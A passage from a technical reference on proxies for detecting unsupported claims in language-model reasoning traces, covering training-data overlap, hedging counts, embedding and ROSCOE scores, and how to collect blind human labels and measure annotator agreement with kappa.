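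The rule and the LLM judge agreed 77.6% of the time overall, but agreement varied by model. Under the default prompt, it was about 98% for each of the two larger models, because both methods rejected nearly everything, and 53.9% for Qwen3.5-9B. A second judge assessed whether each answer was correct, seeing only the question and the answer. Its "correct" verdicts were right 87.5% of the time for Qwen3.5-397B but only 11.5% of the time for Qwen3.5-9B. Accepting every Qwen3.5-9B answer would have been right almost as often, since 10.9% of them were correct. Nobody in this study labelled the answers for support by hand, so the results show how the rule behaves without measuring how often it is right about support.

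### Overlap with the training data

If no source is available, a program can compare a text with the data that the model learned from. The idea is that models make more mistakes about things they have rarely seen. Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, tested this with RedPajama-INCITE, a family of small models whose training data are public. They built an index of 1.3 trillion tokens that returns the number of times any sequence occurs. They then looked up runs of one to five tokens (n-grams) from each question and shorter runs from each answer. The simplest score is the average count:

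score(*z*) = (1 / |G(*z*)|) × Σ count(*g*), summed over all *g* in G(*z*),

where *z* is the question or answer and G(*z*) is the set of its n-grams. A second score estimates how likely each token is to follow the ones before it, judging by the counts alone.

The counts only weakly predicted whether an answer was correct. For two sets of general-knowledge questions, the frequency of the question's wording separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of about 0.6. For CoQA, where the model answers from a supplied passage, the frequency of the question's wording had no measurable predictive value, but the count of the complete answer helped. Accuracy didn't rise steadily with the answer's count, and very common phrases were often wrong, which Zhang and colleagues attributed to memorised or formulaic text. The probability the model assigned to its answer was a better predictor than any of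 the counts.

Zhang and colleagues also trained classifiers on balanced data, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. When a small decision tree used the counts as well as the answer's probability, its accuracy rose from 77.3% to 78.1% on TriviaQA, from 71.2% to 72.8% on CoQA and from 58.8% to 72.7% on NQ-Open. The NQ-Open gain may be overstated, because results there varied a lot between repeated runs and a simple threshold on the answer's probability already reached 64.2%. The larger feature set also included the question's probability, so the counts may not explain all of the improvement.

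These figures measure wrong answers, not unsupported claims. The labels came from comparing each answer with a reference answer, by exact match or ROUGE-L, and no person judged support. The counts could easily be higher for an unsupported claim than for a supported one. "Flu outbreak" must occur many times in any large collection of web text, while the exact number of patients at one clinic in March probably doesn't occur at all, even if the source states it. The method also requires access to the training data, which most developers don't publish.

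### Hedging words inside the trace

Some proxies count words that signal doubt in the trace, such as "perhaps", "might" or "guess", without using the source. Researchers have mostly compared these hedges with whether the final answer was right, not with whether each claim has support. Step 4 of the clinic trace contains no hedge, so a hedge count would miss it, but would have flagged the more careful wording "A flu outbreak may have caused the rise".

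Vanhoyweghen, Verbeken and colleagues (2025), in *Lexical Hints of Accuracy in LLM Reasoning Chains*, measured the share of sentences in each trace that contained a word from a fixed list of hedges. They used traces by DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on Omni-MATH, a set of 4,428 mathematics problems, and on 2,088 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder test. Traces with more hedging were less often right, but the correlations were small. For DeepSeek-R1, they were −0.24 on Omni-MATH and −0.10 on Humanity's Last Exam. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, they were −0.14 and −0.04, the latter statistically indistinguishable from zero. Even the strongest correlation accounts for less than 6% of the variation in correctness.

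Words chosen for their association with wrong answers predicted errors better than a list of hedges did. Vanhoyweghen and colleagues looked for words that were associated with lower accuracy for both models on both tests. The top words were "complexity", "guess", "stuck" and "hard", though the 25 they chose also include "four", "called" and "per", which don't express doubt. A rule that marks an answer wrong if its trace contains any of the five worst words had a Matthews correlation (0 for guessing, 1 for perfect prediction) of 0.305 on Omni-MATH and 0.215 on Humanity's Last Exam. The models' stated confidence reached only 0.065 and 0.085. These results may be too favourable, because the researchers seem to have chosen and tested the words on the same questions.

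Models also express doubt and then resolve it by checking. Pandey, Raghu and Pandey (2026), in *SELFDOUBT*, therefore divide the number of hedges *h* by the number of checking phrases *v*, such as "verify" or "let me check", plus one:

ratio = *h* / (*v* + 1).

A trace with six hedges and two checks scores 6 / (2 + 1) = 2, and one with six hedges and eleven checks scores 6 / (11 + 1) = 0.5. A higher ratio means more unresolved doubt. Since models differ in their wording, the method builds a separate list of phrases for each model from 90 of its traces, without knowing which answers were right.

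Across 5,455 traces from seven models on three multiple-choice tests, the ratio had a mean AUROC of 0.751 for telling right answers from wrong ones. Stated confidence did about as well (0.745), and the two together reached 0.790. Traces with no hedges were the most reliable, leading to the right answer 96.1% of the time, compared with about 80% for all traces. They made up a quarter of the total, but the share varied from 53.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 0.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini had only seven such traces, and four were right.

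Pandey and colleagues also rechecked the 54 unhedged traces whose answers the tests had marked wrong. They judged only eight to be real errors and raised their accuracy estimate from 96.1% to 99.4%. They didn't recheck the 1,330 answers marked right, so the correction could only raise the estimate, and 96.1% is the safer figure. They acknowledge that a model trained or prompted to sound confident could defeat the method, and that nobody has tested it on open-ended tasks.

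*LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right* (2026) reports that incorrect reasoning contained more tentative words, such as "might" and "possibly", and more phrases like "I think" and "I realize". *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) examines sentences that open with words like "wait", "but" or "check", which seem to show a model reconsidering. In three models, however, these openings were about as common after the model had settled on its answer as before, so a count of "wait" isn't a reliable measure of the model's uncertainty at that point in the trace.

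Hedging in the answer is a much weaker signal. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) put 142 factual questions to five open-weight models, asking each question once in full and once with a key detail missing. Two people scored the answers. The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, and hedging predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of only 0.56. Hedging is also hard to label. The two raters had a Cohen's kappa of only 0.50 at first and reached full agreement after rereading the definitions and scoring again.

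The gap between 0.751 and 0.56 is large, but the studies measured different texts. Sadi and colleagues turned reasoning off or set it to its lowest level and asked for concise answers, which leaves models little room to express doubt. Pandey and colleagues used multiple-choice questions and searched full reasoning traces, or summaries of them, for phrases from lists fitted to each model. Difficulty may also explain part of the signal in traces. Vanhoyweghen and colleagues found about twice as much hedging on the harder of their two tests and warn that hedging words may just be more common around difficult problems.

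## Scoring distance from the source with embeddings

Word-overlap scores penalise paraphrase. "The practice saw 120 people in March" means nearly the same as step 1 of the clinic trace, but only two of its five content words occur in the note, so its overlap precision is 0.4. Embedding proxies are meant to credit such a claim by comparing meaning instead of spelling.

An encoder is a neural network that converts a text into a vector, or embedding, with a fixed number of values, commonly 384 or 768. The individual values rarely have a meaning a person could name. The vector's direction matters because texts that the encoder represents as similar get vectors that point in similar directions.

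In contrastive training, an encoder receives pairs of texts that belong together, such as a question and its answer, and adjusts its vectors so that paired texts move closer together and other texts move apart. Marín (2026), in *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs*, argues that this rewards shared vocabulary, topic and sentence structure, whether or not a text is true. For the question "What is the capital of Australia?", the answers "Sydney" and "Canberra" should then get nearly the same vector. Marín calls this a working hypothesis and has no proof that it holds for every encoder.

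The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors *u* and *v*:

cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| × |*v*|).

Here *u* · *v* is the sum of the products of corresponding entries, and |*u*| is the length of *u*. The result is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones.

To score a claim *c* against a source with sentences *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on, a program finds the most similar sentence and subtracts its cosine from 1:

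distance(*c*) = 1 − max cos(*c*, *s*ⱼ), with the maximum over all source sentences.

A claim whose embedding is far from the source's is suspect. *Human-Calibrated Automated Testing and Validation of Generative Language Models* (2024) computes each answer sentence's maximum similarity to any part of the source, averages these scores, and separately identifies the sentence with the lowest score.

### A calculation with invented vectors

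The following vectors are invented and have only two entries each, so that the arithmetic is easy to follow.

| Text | Invented vector | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Source sentence 1 (patient numbers) | (4, 3) | 5 |
| Source sentence 2 (nurses) | (5, 12) | 13 |
| Step 3 (contradicted) | (12, 5) | 13 |
| Step 4 (invented flu outbreak) | (−3, 4) | 5 |

Step 3 has a cosine of (12 × 4 + 5 × 3) / (13 × 5) = 0.97 with sentence 1 and (12 × 5 + 5 × 12) / (13 × 13) = 0.71 with sentence 2. The distance for step 3 is 1 minus the higher cosine, or 0.03. Step 4 has a cosine of 0 with sentence 1 and (−3 × 5 + 4 × 12) / (5 × 13) = 0.51 with sentence 2, so its distance is 0.49.

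A cut-off of 0.3 would flag the flu outbreak and pass the contradiction, just as word overlap does. These numbers are invented, so they aren't evidence that a real encoder would behave this way. But Marín's argument implies that it would, because step 3 is about the same clinic, patients and two-month period as the sentence it contradicts.

### Matching token by token

BERTScore applies the same idea to tokens. The encoder gives each token its own vector, which depends on the words around it. For each token in the claim, the program finds the highest cosine with any token in the source, and the average of these values is the precision form:

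precision = (1/*m*) × Σ max cos(*x*ᵢ, *y*ⱼ),

where *x*₁ to *x*ₘ are the claim's tokens and the maximum is over the source's tokens *y*ⱼ. Starting from the source's tokens instead gives the recall form, and F1 combines the two. As with word overlap, the precision form is the one to use for checking support.

Token matching lets "people" match "patients", but like word overlap, it doesn't check how the matched words relate to one another. Step 3 is therefore still likely to score high, although the surrounding words change the vectors a little.

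### ROSCOE's scores for reasoning steps

These scores were first used to compare whole texts, such as a machine translation with a human one. *ROSCOE* (Golovneva, Chen and colleagues, 2022) adapted them to reasoning traces. Some of its 18 scores use embeddings to compare a trace with its source or its steps with one another. Others use an entailment model to detect contradictions, and the rest measure grammar and fluency.

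The central quantity is the alignment of a step *h*ᵢ with the source:

align(*h*ᵢ) = (1 + max cos(*h*ᵢ, *s*ⱼ)) / 2.

This rescales the cosine to run from 0 to 1, where 1 is best. The alignment equals 1 minus half the distance defined above, so it ranks steps in the same order but with half the spread. With the invented vectors, steps 3 and 4 have alignments of 0.98 and 0.75.

Faithfulness-Step is the mean alignment over all steps, which is 0.87 for steps 3 and 4. Faithfulness-Token also includes the alignment of every token in the mean. Since a trace has many more tokens than steps, the token values mostly determine the score. Steps 3 and 4 have 13 words together, so if each word were one token, only 2 of the 15 values averaged would be step values.

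The source in these formulas includes the question as well as the problem statement, so a step can score well by restating the question.

ROSCOE also has a score named Hallucination, but it requires a reference chain, which is a correct step-by-step solution. Write align(*h*ᵢ, *s*) for the alignment with the source and align(*h*ᵢ, *r*) for the alignment with the reference chain. Then:

Hallucination = 1 − max [(1 − align(*h*ᵢ, *s*)) × (1 − align(*h*ᵢ, *r*))], with the maximum over all steps.

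Including the reference solution keeps the score from penalizing steps that draw on relevant common knowledge. Suppose "April has 30 days" has an alignment of 0.75 with the clinic note. If the reference solution contains the same sentence, the second factor is 0 and the step doesn't lower the score. If the closest reference step also has an alignment of 0.75, the product is 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.06 and the score is at most 0.94. If no cosine is negative, neither factor exceeds 0.5, so the score stays between 0.75 and 1.

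These proxies are meant to work without ground truth such as a reference solution, so the relevant parts of ROSCOE are Faithfulness-Step and its variants.

### Results on artificial errors

Golovneva and colleagues first tested the suite on six datasets of worked solutions. EntailmentBank and ProofWriter contain deductions from stated facts. MATH, AQUA and ASDIV contain math problems, and EQASC contains explanations of everyday facts. The researchers corrupted half of the solutions using 12 rules. Some rules repeated, removed or reordered steps, and others negated a statement or changed a number. One rule inserted a random step from another solution in the same dataset to imitate a hallucination.

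They measured success with Somers' *D*, which for a yes-or-no label is a rescaled AUROC:

*D* = 2 × AUROC − 1.

A value of 1 means every clean trace scored higher than every corrupted one, 0 is no better than guessing, and a negative value means corrupted traces tended to score higher.

With an encoder trained for the task, the best alignment score reached a *D* between 0.763 and 1.000 on each dataset, compared with 0.106 to 0.365 for ROUGE-L, which measures the longest shared word sequence. But each figure is the highest over several scores and all the types of corruption. The best figure on AQUA, 0.971, comes from using a score that compares steps with one another to detect a repeated step. On AQUA's inserted steps, Faithfulness-Step had a *D* of only 0.165, equivalent to an AUROC of 0.58. An inserted step from a different problem still looks like algebra, and averaging its score with those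 of the other steps makes it even harder to detect.

Faithfulness-Step did much better on AQUA's negated steps, with a *D* of 0.826, because its encoder was trained to place a source close to its correct solution and far from a corrupted one. The training data included many negated steps as examples of bad matches. This qualifies Marín's argument by showing that an encoder can learn to separate texts with nearly the same vocabulary. However, the same rules generated the corruptions in the training and test data, so the result may not extend to errors that models make on their own.

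Even this encoder missed some negations. In one EntailmentBank example about hunting, the last step was the conclusion that if the animal population falls to zero, the animal "will not be extinct". The trace still scored 0.983 out of 1 when it was embedded whole as one vector.

### Results on human labels

The more relevant test used 965 traces written by language models, mostly GPT-3. Five expert annotators answered yes-or-no questions about each step. Two of the questions bear on support:

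- A step contains a *hallucination* if it adds information that isn't in the problem and is irrelevant or wrong.
- A step contains a *factuality* error if it contradicts the problem while still talking about largely the same things.

The hallucination label is narrower than "unsupported" because it excludes additions that are true and relevant. The factuality label is close to what this reference calls a contradicted claim. The table gives Somers' *D* between each label and Faithfulness-Step, computed with the specially trained encoder.

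| Dataset | Traces | With hallucination | *D*, hallucination | With factuality error | *D*, factuality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (questions about a passage) | 210 | 4 | 0.14 | 19 | 0.50 |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 200 | 8 | −0.14 | 56 | 0.01 |
| e-SNLI (does one sentence imply another?) | 151 | 4 | −0.15 | 15 | 0.10 |
| CosmosQA (everyday stories) | 195 | 9 | 0.26 | 44 | 0.15 |
| SemEval (everyday stories) | 209 | 2 | 0.69 | 31 | 0.19 |

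Only the 0.50 for factuality errors in DROP (an AUROC of 0.75) is statistically significant. None of the hallucination results differs significantly from chance, which is unsurprising with only 27 labelled traces in all. The 0.69 for SemEval is high but depends on two traces.

One of those two is about someone cooking an omelette. The model's answer mentions "the person cooking the omelet and the nurse", although the story has no nurse. The trace's Faithfulness-Step score was 0.776. In another SemEval story, someone wraps a tie for Father's Day, and the model correctly rejects the suggestion that the present was for Christmas. That trace has no error but scored lower, at 0.635.

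The factuality results are more informative because they come from 165 traces, but they are poor outside DROP. On GSM8K, the score was no better than guessing. One GSM8K problem was to find the total price of two sandwiches, two bags of chips and two cookies, plus delivery and a tip. The model counted only one of each item. Its Faithfulness-Token score was still 0.801, among the highest in the dataset, because its reasoning included all the right items and prices.

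Faithfulness-Step also gives high scores to copied sentences. In DROP, its *D* for redundant steps was −0.57, so traces with unnecessary content usually scored higher than traces without it. This is reasonable for a measure of support, because copied sentences are supported, but padding can therefore produce a high average.

Golovneva and colleagues report that ROSCOE outperforms the older measures on all five human-labelled datasets. That claim is based on the best result across all error types, and most of it is unrelated to the source. For the alignment scores with the specially trained encoder, the best result on four of the five datasets came from a repetition score predicting redundancy. The detailed results include 90 correlations with the hallucination label, covering six reference-free embedding scores, three encoders and five datasets. Two were significant, fewer than the four or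 five expected by chance, and both came from the repetition score, which does not use the source.

The Hallucination score did better on GSM8K, where human-written solutions were available. Its *D* for hallucinations was between 0.37 and 0.63, depending on the encoder. But plain word overlap with the reference solution reached 0.53, and the Hallucination score predicted missing steps better than it predicted hallucinations. The score seems to measure mostly how far a trace departs from a correct solution. On e-SNLI, the other dataset with references, its *D* was between −0.02 and −0.21, and none of these values were significant.

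Later comparisons of embedding similarity with other methods have given mixed results. BERTScore did worse than K-Precision in Adlakha and colleagues' study, perhaps because a wrong date has a vector close to the right date's and gets partial credit. Marín collected 212 questions, each with a correct answer and a false one that a non-expert wrote from memory. The correct answer had the higher cosine similarity to the question in 69% to 78% of pairs, depending on the encoder, while a small entailment model ranked it higher in 57.5%. Neither method had a source in that test, so it provides little evidence about which is better at checking support.

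### Comparing the source with the question

A model that ignores its source may still write something relevant, because it can take its topic from the question. The *Semantic Grounding Index* (2025) tries to detect this by comparing two distances. For a question *q*, a context *c* (the retrieved source) and a response *r*, it is

SGI = θ(*r*, *q*) / θ(*r*, *c*),

where θ is the angle between two vectors. An Index above 1 means that the response is closer to the context than to the question, and below 1 means the opposite. A response at 60° from the question and 40° from the context has an Index of 1.5. One that mostly rephrases the question might be 30° from it and 50° from the context, giving 0.6.

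The Index uses angles because 1 minus the cosine can make a detour shorter than the direct route, which an ordinary distance never does. For vectors at 0°, 45° and 90°, 1 minus the cosine gives a distance of 1 from the first to the last, but only 0.29 + 0.29 = 0.58 when going through the middle one. With angles, both routes come to 90°. Ranking claims by a single distance gives the same order with either measure, since a larger angle always means a smaller cosine, but ratios between distances change.

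The Index is a ratio whose denominator approaches zero as a response approaches the context. A response 5° from the context scores twice as high as one at 10°, even though both are nearly copies of it, so an average over many responses can depend on a few of them. The Index also requires the question and the source to be separate texts, which rules out most mathematical word problems.

Marín limits the claim for the Index to responses that stay close to the question. A response that is far from both the question and the context could have almost any ratio. The Index may also miss contradictions. Step 3 of the clinic trace should be much closer to the note than to a question such as "Why was the clinic busier in April?", so it would probably get a high Index. On HaluEval, a benchmark with invented answers, the Index had a mean AUROC of 0.805 over five encoders, lower than the 0.941 for plain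 cosine similarity.

### Distances between answers, without a source

Ricco, Cima and Di Pietro (2025), in *Hallucination Detection*, asked whether hallucinated answers occupy a different part of the embedding space from genuine ones. Their method doesn't compare an answer with a source at all. It works as follows:

1. Collect answers that count as hallucinated and answers that count as genuine.
2. Extract between one and ten keywords from each answer and turn them into a vector.
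3. Measure the distances between all pairs of answers within each group, and estimate how common each distance is.
4. For a new answer, measure its distance to every answer in both groups and choose the group whose pattern of distances fits better.

They used the Minkowski distance, a family of measures with an adjustable exponent *p*:

*d*(*x*, *y*) = (Σ |*x*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ|^*p*)^(1/*p*).

With *p* = 2 this is ordinary straight-line distance. Lower values of *p* give more weight to many small differences. Suppose one pair of vectors differs by 1 in a single entry, and another differs by 0.25 in each of four entries. With *p* = 2 the distances are 1 and 0.5, with *p* = 1 both are 1, and with *p* = 0.5 they are 1 and 4.

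Two small models, Llama 2 and Llama 3, answered the same 64 questions about events between September 2022 and September 2023. Llama 2's training data ended before that period and Llama 3's ended after it. Ricco and colleagues therefore counted every Llama 2 answer as hallucinated and every Llama 3 answer as genuine, without having anyone read them. The best setting reached 66% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. It used one keyword per answer, *p* = 0.5 and eight training answers per question from each model. The other settings in their table reached between 47% and 63%.

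Even the 66% is hard to interpret as hallucination detection. All the "hallucinated" answers came from one model and all the "genuine" answers from another, so the method may have learned to tell the two models' writing apart. Ricco and colleagues observe that answers from one model tend to be closer to each other than to another model's answers, and they acknowledge that some Llama 3 answers were probably wrong. The test answers were new responses to the same 64 questions, and the researchers chose the best setting by its test accuracy, which also raises the figure. They rank their method second among 11, but the other ten results come from a different set of questions.

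This method cannot determine whether a trace's source supports a particular claim. Changing *p* could still be worth trying in a source-based score. On vectors of length 1, straight-line distance (*p* = 2) ranks claims exactly as cosine does, so only other values of *p* can change the order.

### Choosing an encoder, a chunk size and an average

Changing the encoder can shift every score. Marín measured the cosine between the correct and the false answer to the same HaluEval question, and the average was 0.104 with all-mpnet-base-v2 but 0.777 with gte-small. A rule that treats any cosine above 0.5 as a match would classify the typical pair as unrelated with the first encoder and similar with the second, so each encoder needs its own cut-off. Rankings were more consistent across encoders, with an average correlation of 0.85 between their Index scores.

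A cut-off chosen on one dataset may not carry over to new material. *The Semantic Illusion* (2025) arrived at a cut-off of 0.474 on one dataset and 0.060 on another, using the same encoder. Golovneva and colleagues saw similar shifts and also found that their scores varied by about 0.01 between runs unless they fixed the random seed. Faithfulness-Step scores on GSM8K all lay between 0.60 and 0.81, so even a variation of 0.01 can move a claim across the cut-off.

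Chunk size is the amount of source text behind each vector. A vector for the entire clinic note would mostly reflect patient numbers, so the copied claim "Two nurses left in April" would match it less well than the sentence it came from. Many encoders also ignore text past a length limit, so a single vector for a long document may represent only its opening. Small chunks cause trouble when a claim combines facts. For example, "Two nurses left in the month when the clinic treated 150 patients" draws on two sentences in the note and fully matches neither. A reasonable compromise is to embed each sentence and each pair of neighbouring sentences, then keep the best match.

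Taking the highest cosine over all chunks favours long sources, because adding text can raise a claim's maximum but never lower it. If each irrelevant sentence independently has a 1% chance of matching an unsupported claim well enough for it to pass, the claim will pass 63% of the time against a source with 100 such sentences. Scores from a two-sentence note and a hundred-page report are therefore not comparable.

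Averaging similarity over the source sentences is usually worse than taking the maximum. Suppose a claim copies one sentence of a 100-sentence report and has a cosine of 0.2 with each of the others. Its mean is (1 + 99 × 0.2) / 100 ≈ 0.21. A vague remark with a cosine of 0.3 to every sentence would have a higher mean.

Combining steps involves a similar choice, and taking the maximum distance, or equivalently the lowest alignment, has its own drawback. Two ProofWriter examples from ROSCOE show it. In one, the trace reads "The bear visits the cow. Erin is round." The sentence about Erin is in the source, and the one about the bear is a random insertion. Faithfulness-Step gave this trace 0.602. The other trace is a correct proof that reads "Gary is red. All red things are nice. Gary is nice." Its first two sentences are in the source and its last follows from them. It scored 0.740.

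The mean scores rank the two traces correctly. But if the copied sentences each scored 1, as exact matches should, then the inserted sentence had an alignment of 0.20 and the valid conclusion 0.22. A rule based on each trace's lowest-scoring step would barely distinguish the two traces, and any cut-off that flagged the inserted sentence with even a small margin would also flag the valid conclusion.

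## Collecting blind human labels

The human labels for ROSCOE included too few hallucinations to show whether its scores could detect them. Better planning can prevent this. The steps, in order, are to write the criterion, choose the labels, draw the sample, hide anything that could influence the annotators, have two people label the items, measure their agreement, and resolve disagreements.

### Writing the criterion and choosing the labels

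The criterion should be a question that annotators can answer from the source, such as "Does the source state this claim, or does the claim follow from it without outside knowledge?" Annotators also need shared rules for outside knowledge, earlier reasoning steps and rounding, such as whether a 25% rise in the source supports "patients rose by about a third". If they settle these points separately, they will disagree even when they read carefully.

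Labels collected for another purpose may not measure whether claims are supported. Annotators for *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) judged whether a trace reflects the model's internal reasoning, so their labels can't validate a proxy for support. They could also answer "uncertain", which is useful because annotators without that option have to guess, and nobody can later tell their guesses from their judgements.

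A yes-or-no label doesn't show whether a supported claim was copied or derived. *CrossTrace* (Bouras, 2026) uses three labels: grounded, inferred and fabricated. In the clinic trace, step 1 is grounded, step 2 is inferred and step 4 is fabricated. The inferred label lets us count how many of a proxy's false alarms fall on derived claims. Step 3 doesn't clearly fit any of the three labels, because its figure is in the source but belongs to another month, so it is sensible to add a fourth label for contradictions.

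CrossTrace contains 1,389 traces that Claude Sonnet 4 extracted from scientific papers. Bouras checked 678 steps from 150 of the traces and judged 676 grounded, two inferred and none fabricated. This result reflects well on the dataset, but the labels can't be used to validate a proxy because recall and AUROC can't be calculated without unsupported claims.

The result also depends on one annotator, the paper's first author, who made the final decisions after an automated check. Few fabrications were likely, because the extraction prompt required a quotation for every step and the dataset left out low-confidence extractions. If the steps were independent and every label were right, zero out of 678 would put the true rate below about 0.4% with 95% confidence. The assumption about the labels is the weaker one. Bouras rated the supporting quotation as only partly accurate for 278 steps (41%),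 often because it matched the paper's wording loosely or came from another section. A stricter reader might have called some of those steps inferred.

People differ on when to use "partially supported" as an extra label. In *SimInter* (2026), a study of simulated users for recommender systems, three annotators judged the same 105 claims. They labelled 24.8%, 41.9% and 68.6% of the claims fully supported, but each found at least 88% either fully or partly supported. Splitting mixed sentences into separate claims before labelling removes much of the need for a "partially supported" label.

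### Drawing the sample

Errors should be common among the claims that the proxy flags, so labeling only those claims takes the least work. This shows how many flags are right, but it can't reveal the errors that the proxy misses. In the clinic trace, an annotator who checked only steps 2 and 4 would never see the contradiction in step 3.

A random sample includes misses, but it may contain very few unsupported claims. At a prevalence of 6%, 300 random claims include about 18. It is better to sort the claims into bands by score and sample randomly from every band, taking a larger share from the most suspicious bands. Covering the whole range also keeps the labels useful if the cut-off changes. The sample should come from many traces, because one invented detail, such as the flu outbreak, can reappear in several steps of the same trace.

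Oversampling suspicious claims distorts the totals, so each label needs a weight equal to the number of claims in its band divided by the number labelled in that band. The following example uses invented counts and only two bands.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claims in the band | 500 | 9,500 |
| Claims labelled | 100 | 200 |
| Unsupported claims found | 40 | 4 |
| Weight of each label | 5 | 47.5 |
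| Estimated unsupported claims | 200 | 190 |

Without weights, the proxy seems to have caught 40 of 44 unsupported claims, a recall of 91%. With weights, the estimate is 200 of 390, or 51%, and estimated prevalence falls from 14.7% to 3.9%. The weighted recall depends heavily on the four misses. If annotators had found only two misses, it would be 68%, so the unflagged bands need more labels than one might expect from their low error rate.

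Behnam, Huang and colleagues (2026) faced the same problem in *RealCompanion* with conversations between people and an AI companion. They wanted to study messages that depend on something said much earlier, but only 3.4% of a random sample did, or 40 cases. They therefore added a set with more of these messages and a control set of conversation openings, which depend on nothing earlier. Only the random sample can show how common the dependent messages are.

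Easy items can also make a validation look better than it is. In a pilot for *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), an LLM judge agreed with a human annotator on 91% of 23 items from BBH, a set of reasoning tasks. Those items came from an easy group, and agreement was lower on a larger sample.

### Hiding what could steer the annotator

Annotators need to see the claim, the source, the criterion, and enough of the trace to tell what words such as "this" refer to. Four other pieces of information can bias them.

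| What to hide | What could happen otherwise |
|---|---|
| The proxy's score | Annotators look harder for faults in low-scoring claims, so the proxy partly agrees with itself. |
| An LLM judge's verdict | Annotators accept the verdict instead of reading the source. |
| The model's name | Annotators give a model with a good reputation the benefit of the doubt. |
| The final answer and whether it is right | A right answer makes the steps before it look sound. |

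The last of these matters because, as the GRACE data showed, traces with bad steps often reach right answers. Scores can also leak through the labelling software. Highlighting every word that the claim shares with the source saves reading time, but it also shows the annotator the overlap that the lexical proxy measures. Sorting claims by score, or giving annotators a batch they know contains only flagged claims, also reveals information about the scores.

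*CrossHallu* (Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman, 2026) used GPT-4o to mark answers from six models as hallucinated or not. To check whether these labels were reliable, an expert fluent in Arabic and English labelled 180 answers without seeing them. The expert saw only the question, the reference answer and the model's response, and agreed with GPT-4o on 91.1% of the answers.

Showing the annotator the reference answer made sense because GPT-4o had used it too. A test of support would show the source instead, because a reference answer would push annotators towards judging truth. The CrossHallu rule combines truth and support, since it counts a response as a hallucination if it is "factually incorrect, fabricated, or unsupported". The study also had only one annotator, so it can't show whether a second person would have applied that rule the same way.

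*RECAP* (Kang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of training models that reason about images. Ten annotators each saw 100 images, each with a question and three reasoning chains, one from each method, and ranked the chains by how well they were grounded in the image. The interface hid the methods' names and shuffled the chains separately for each annotator. It also masked the correct answer, and annotators couldn't turn the mask off once they had opened an item.

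Annotators who can't see the correct answer still see the conclusion a chain reaches, and they may be able to check it against the image. A stricter design for text would show the trace only up to the claim under review. Neither study labelled the same items with and without blinding, so they don't show how large the bias would have been without it.

### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

Two people should label every item independently, or at least a random part of the sample if money is short. The share of items on which they agree is easy to calculate, but it can be high by chance when most claims are supported. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

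κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ),

where *P*ₒ is the observed agreement and *P*ₑ is the agreement expected if each person kept the same overall rate of flags but placed them at random. In both columns below, two annotators label 100 claims and agree on 92.

| | Each flags 50 | Each flags 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 46 | 2 |
| Only the first annotator flags | 4 | 4 |
| Only the second annotator flags | 4 | 4 |
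| Neither flags | 46 | 90 |
| Observed agreement | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Chance agreement | 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50 | 0.06² + 0.94² = 0.887 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.84 | 0.29 |

With two labels, the adjusted kappa PABAK is 2*P*ₒ − 1, so it contains no information beyond the raw agreement and is 0.84 in both columns of the table. Researchers sometimes treat the drop in ordinary kappa as a defect of the statistic. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) reports that three domain experts labelling parts of reasoning graphs agreed 92.6% of the time, with a kappa of only 0.067. The paper attributes the low kappa to the rarity of errors and prefers PABAK, which is 0.853.

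The lower kappa reflects a real problem. In the right-hand column, each annotator flags six claims, but they share only two, so a proxy trained or tested on one person's flags would mostly miss the other's. *SimInter* has the same problem. Counting partly supported claims as supported reduces its support labels to two, and two of its annotators then agree on 93.3% of claims with a kappa of 0.20. The percentages imply that one rejected seven claims and the other rejected two, with only one in common.

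Rare errors don't always produce a low kappa. In *OmniToM* (2026), a benchmark about what characters in stories believe, a model matched the settled human labels on 97.17% of items in one category, with a kappa of 0.77. Those figures imply chance agreement of about 88%, nearly the same as in the right-hand column. Kappa was higher here because the labels also matched on most of the uncommon cases. Agreement reports should therefore give all four counts, so readers can see how often the annotators flagged the same claims.

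The sampling plan also affects kappa. Alansari and colleagues chose equal numbers of answers that GPT-4o had marked hallucinated and not hallucinated, and found a kappa of 0.82 between GPT-4o and their expert. AC1, another chance-corrected measure, was also 0.82, so they concluded that prevalence had not distorted the result. But the two measures nearly coincide on any balanced sample. If the disagreements were split evenly between the two groups and GPT-4o flagged only 6% of answers in ordinary use, agreement would still be 91.1%, but kappa would fall to 0.51.

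### Settling disagreements

Annotators should calculate agreement before they discuss anything. In the study by Sadi and colleagues, the final labels for hedging matched completely, so only the initial kappa of 0.50 shows how hard the task was.

A third person can then label the disputed claims under the same blinding. This person should see the source and the criterion, but not the first two annotators' labels or reasons, which may bias the new labels. If many disputes have the same cause, such as annotators' use of outside knowledge, it is better to change the criterion and relabel all the affected claims than to settle them one by one.

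Some claims will remain disputed. These are often the hardest to judge, so dropping them makes any proxy look better. It is more honest to keep them under their own label and calculate the proxy's results twice, counting the disputed claims once as supported and once as unsupported.

### How far people agree about reasoning

*The Reasoning Trap* (Shin, 2026) reports some of the lowest agreement between annotators. Ten people judged 30 traces in Korean about claims from FEVER, which uses Wikipedia as evidence. Three people judged 200 traces in English about claims from SciFact, which uses research abstracts. Two people, H and L, judged both sets. Everyone rated each trace's faithfulness to the evidence from 1 to 5 and said whether it contained an unsupported claim.

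On the five-point rating, Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two people, was at most 0.018 in both groups. This measure treats a 4 and a 5 as a complete disagreement, so it can understate agreement on a rating scale. But the English ratings also showed poor agreement in other ways. All three people gave the same score to 4.5% of the traces, compared with the 4% expected if they had chosen scores at random. For a quarter of the traces, the scores included both a 1 and a 5.

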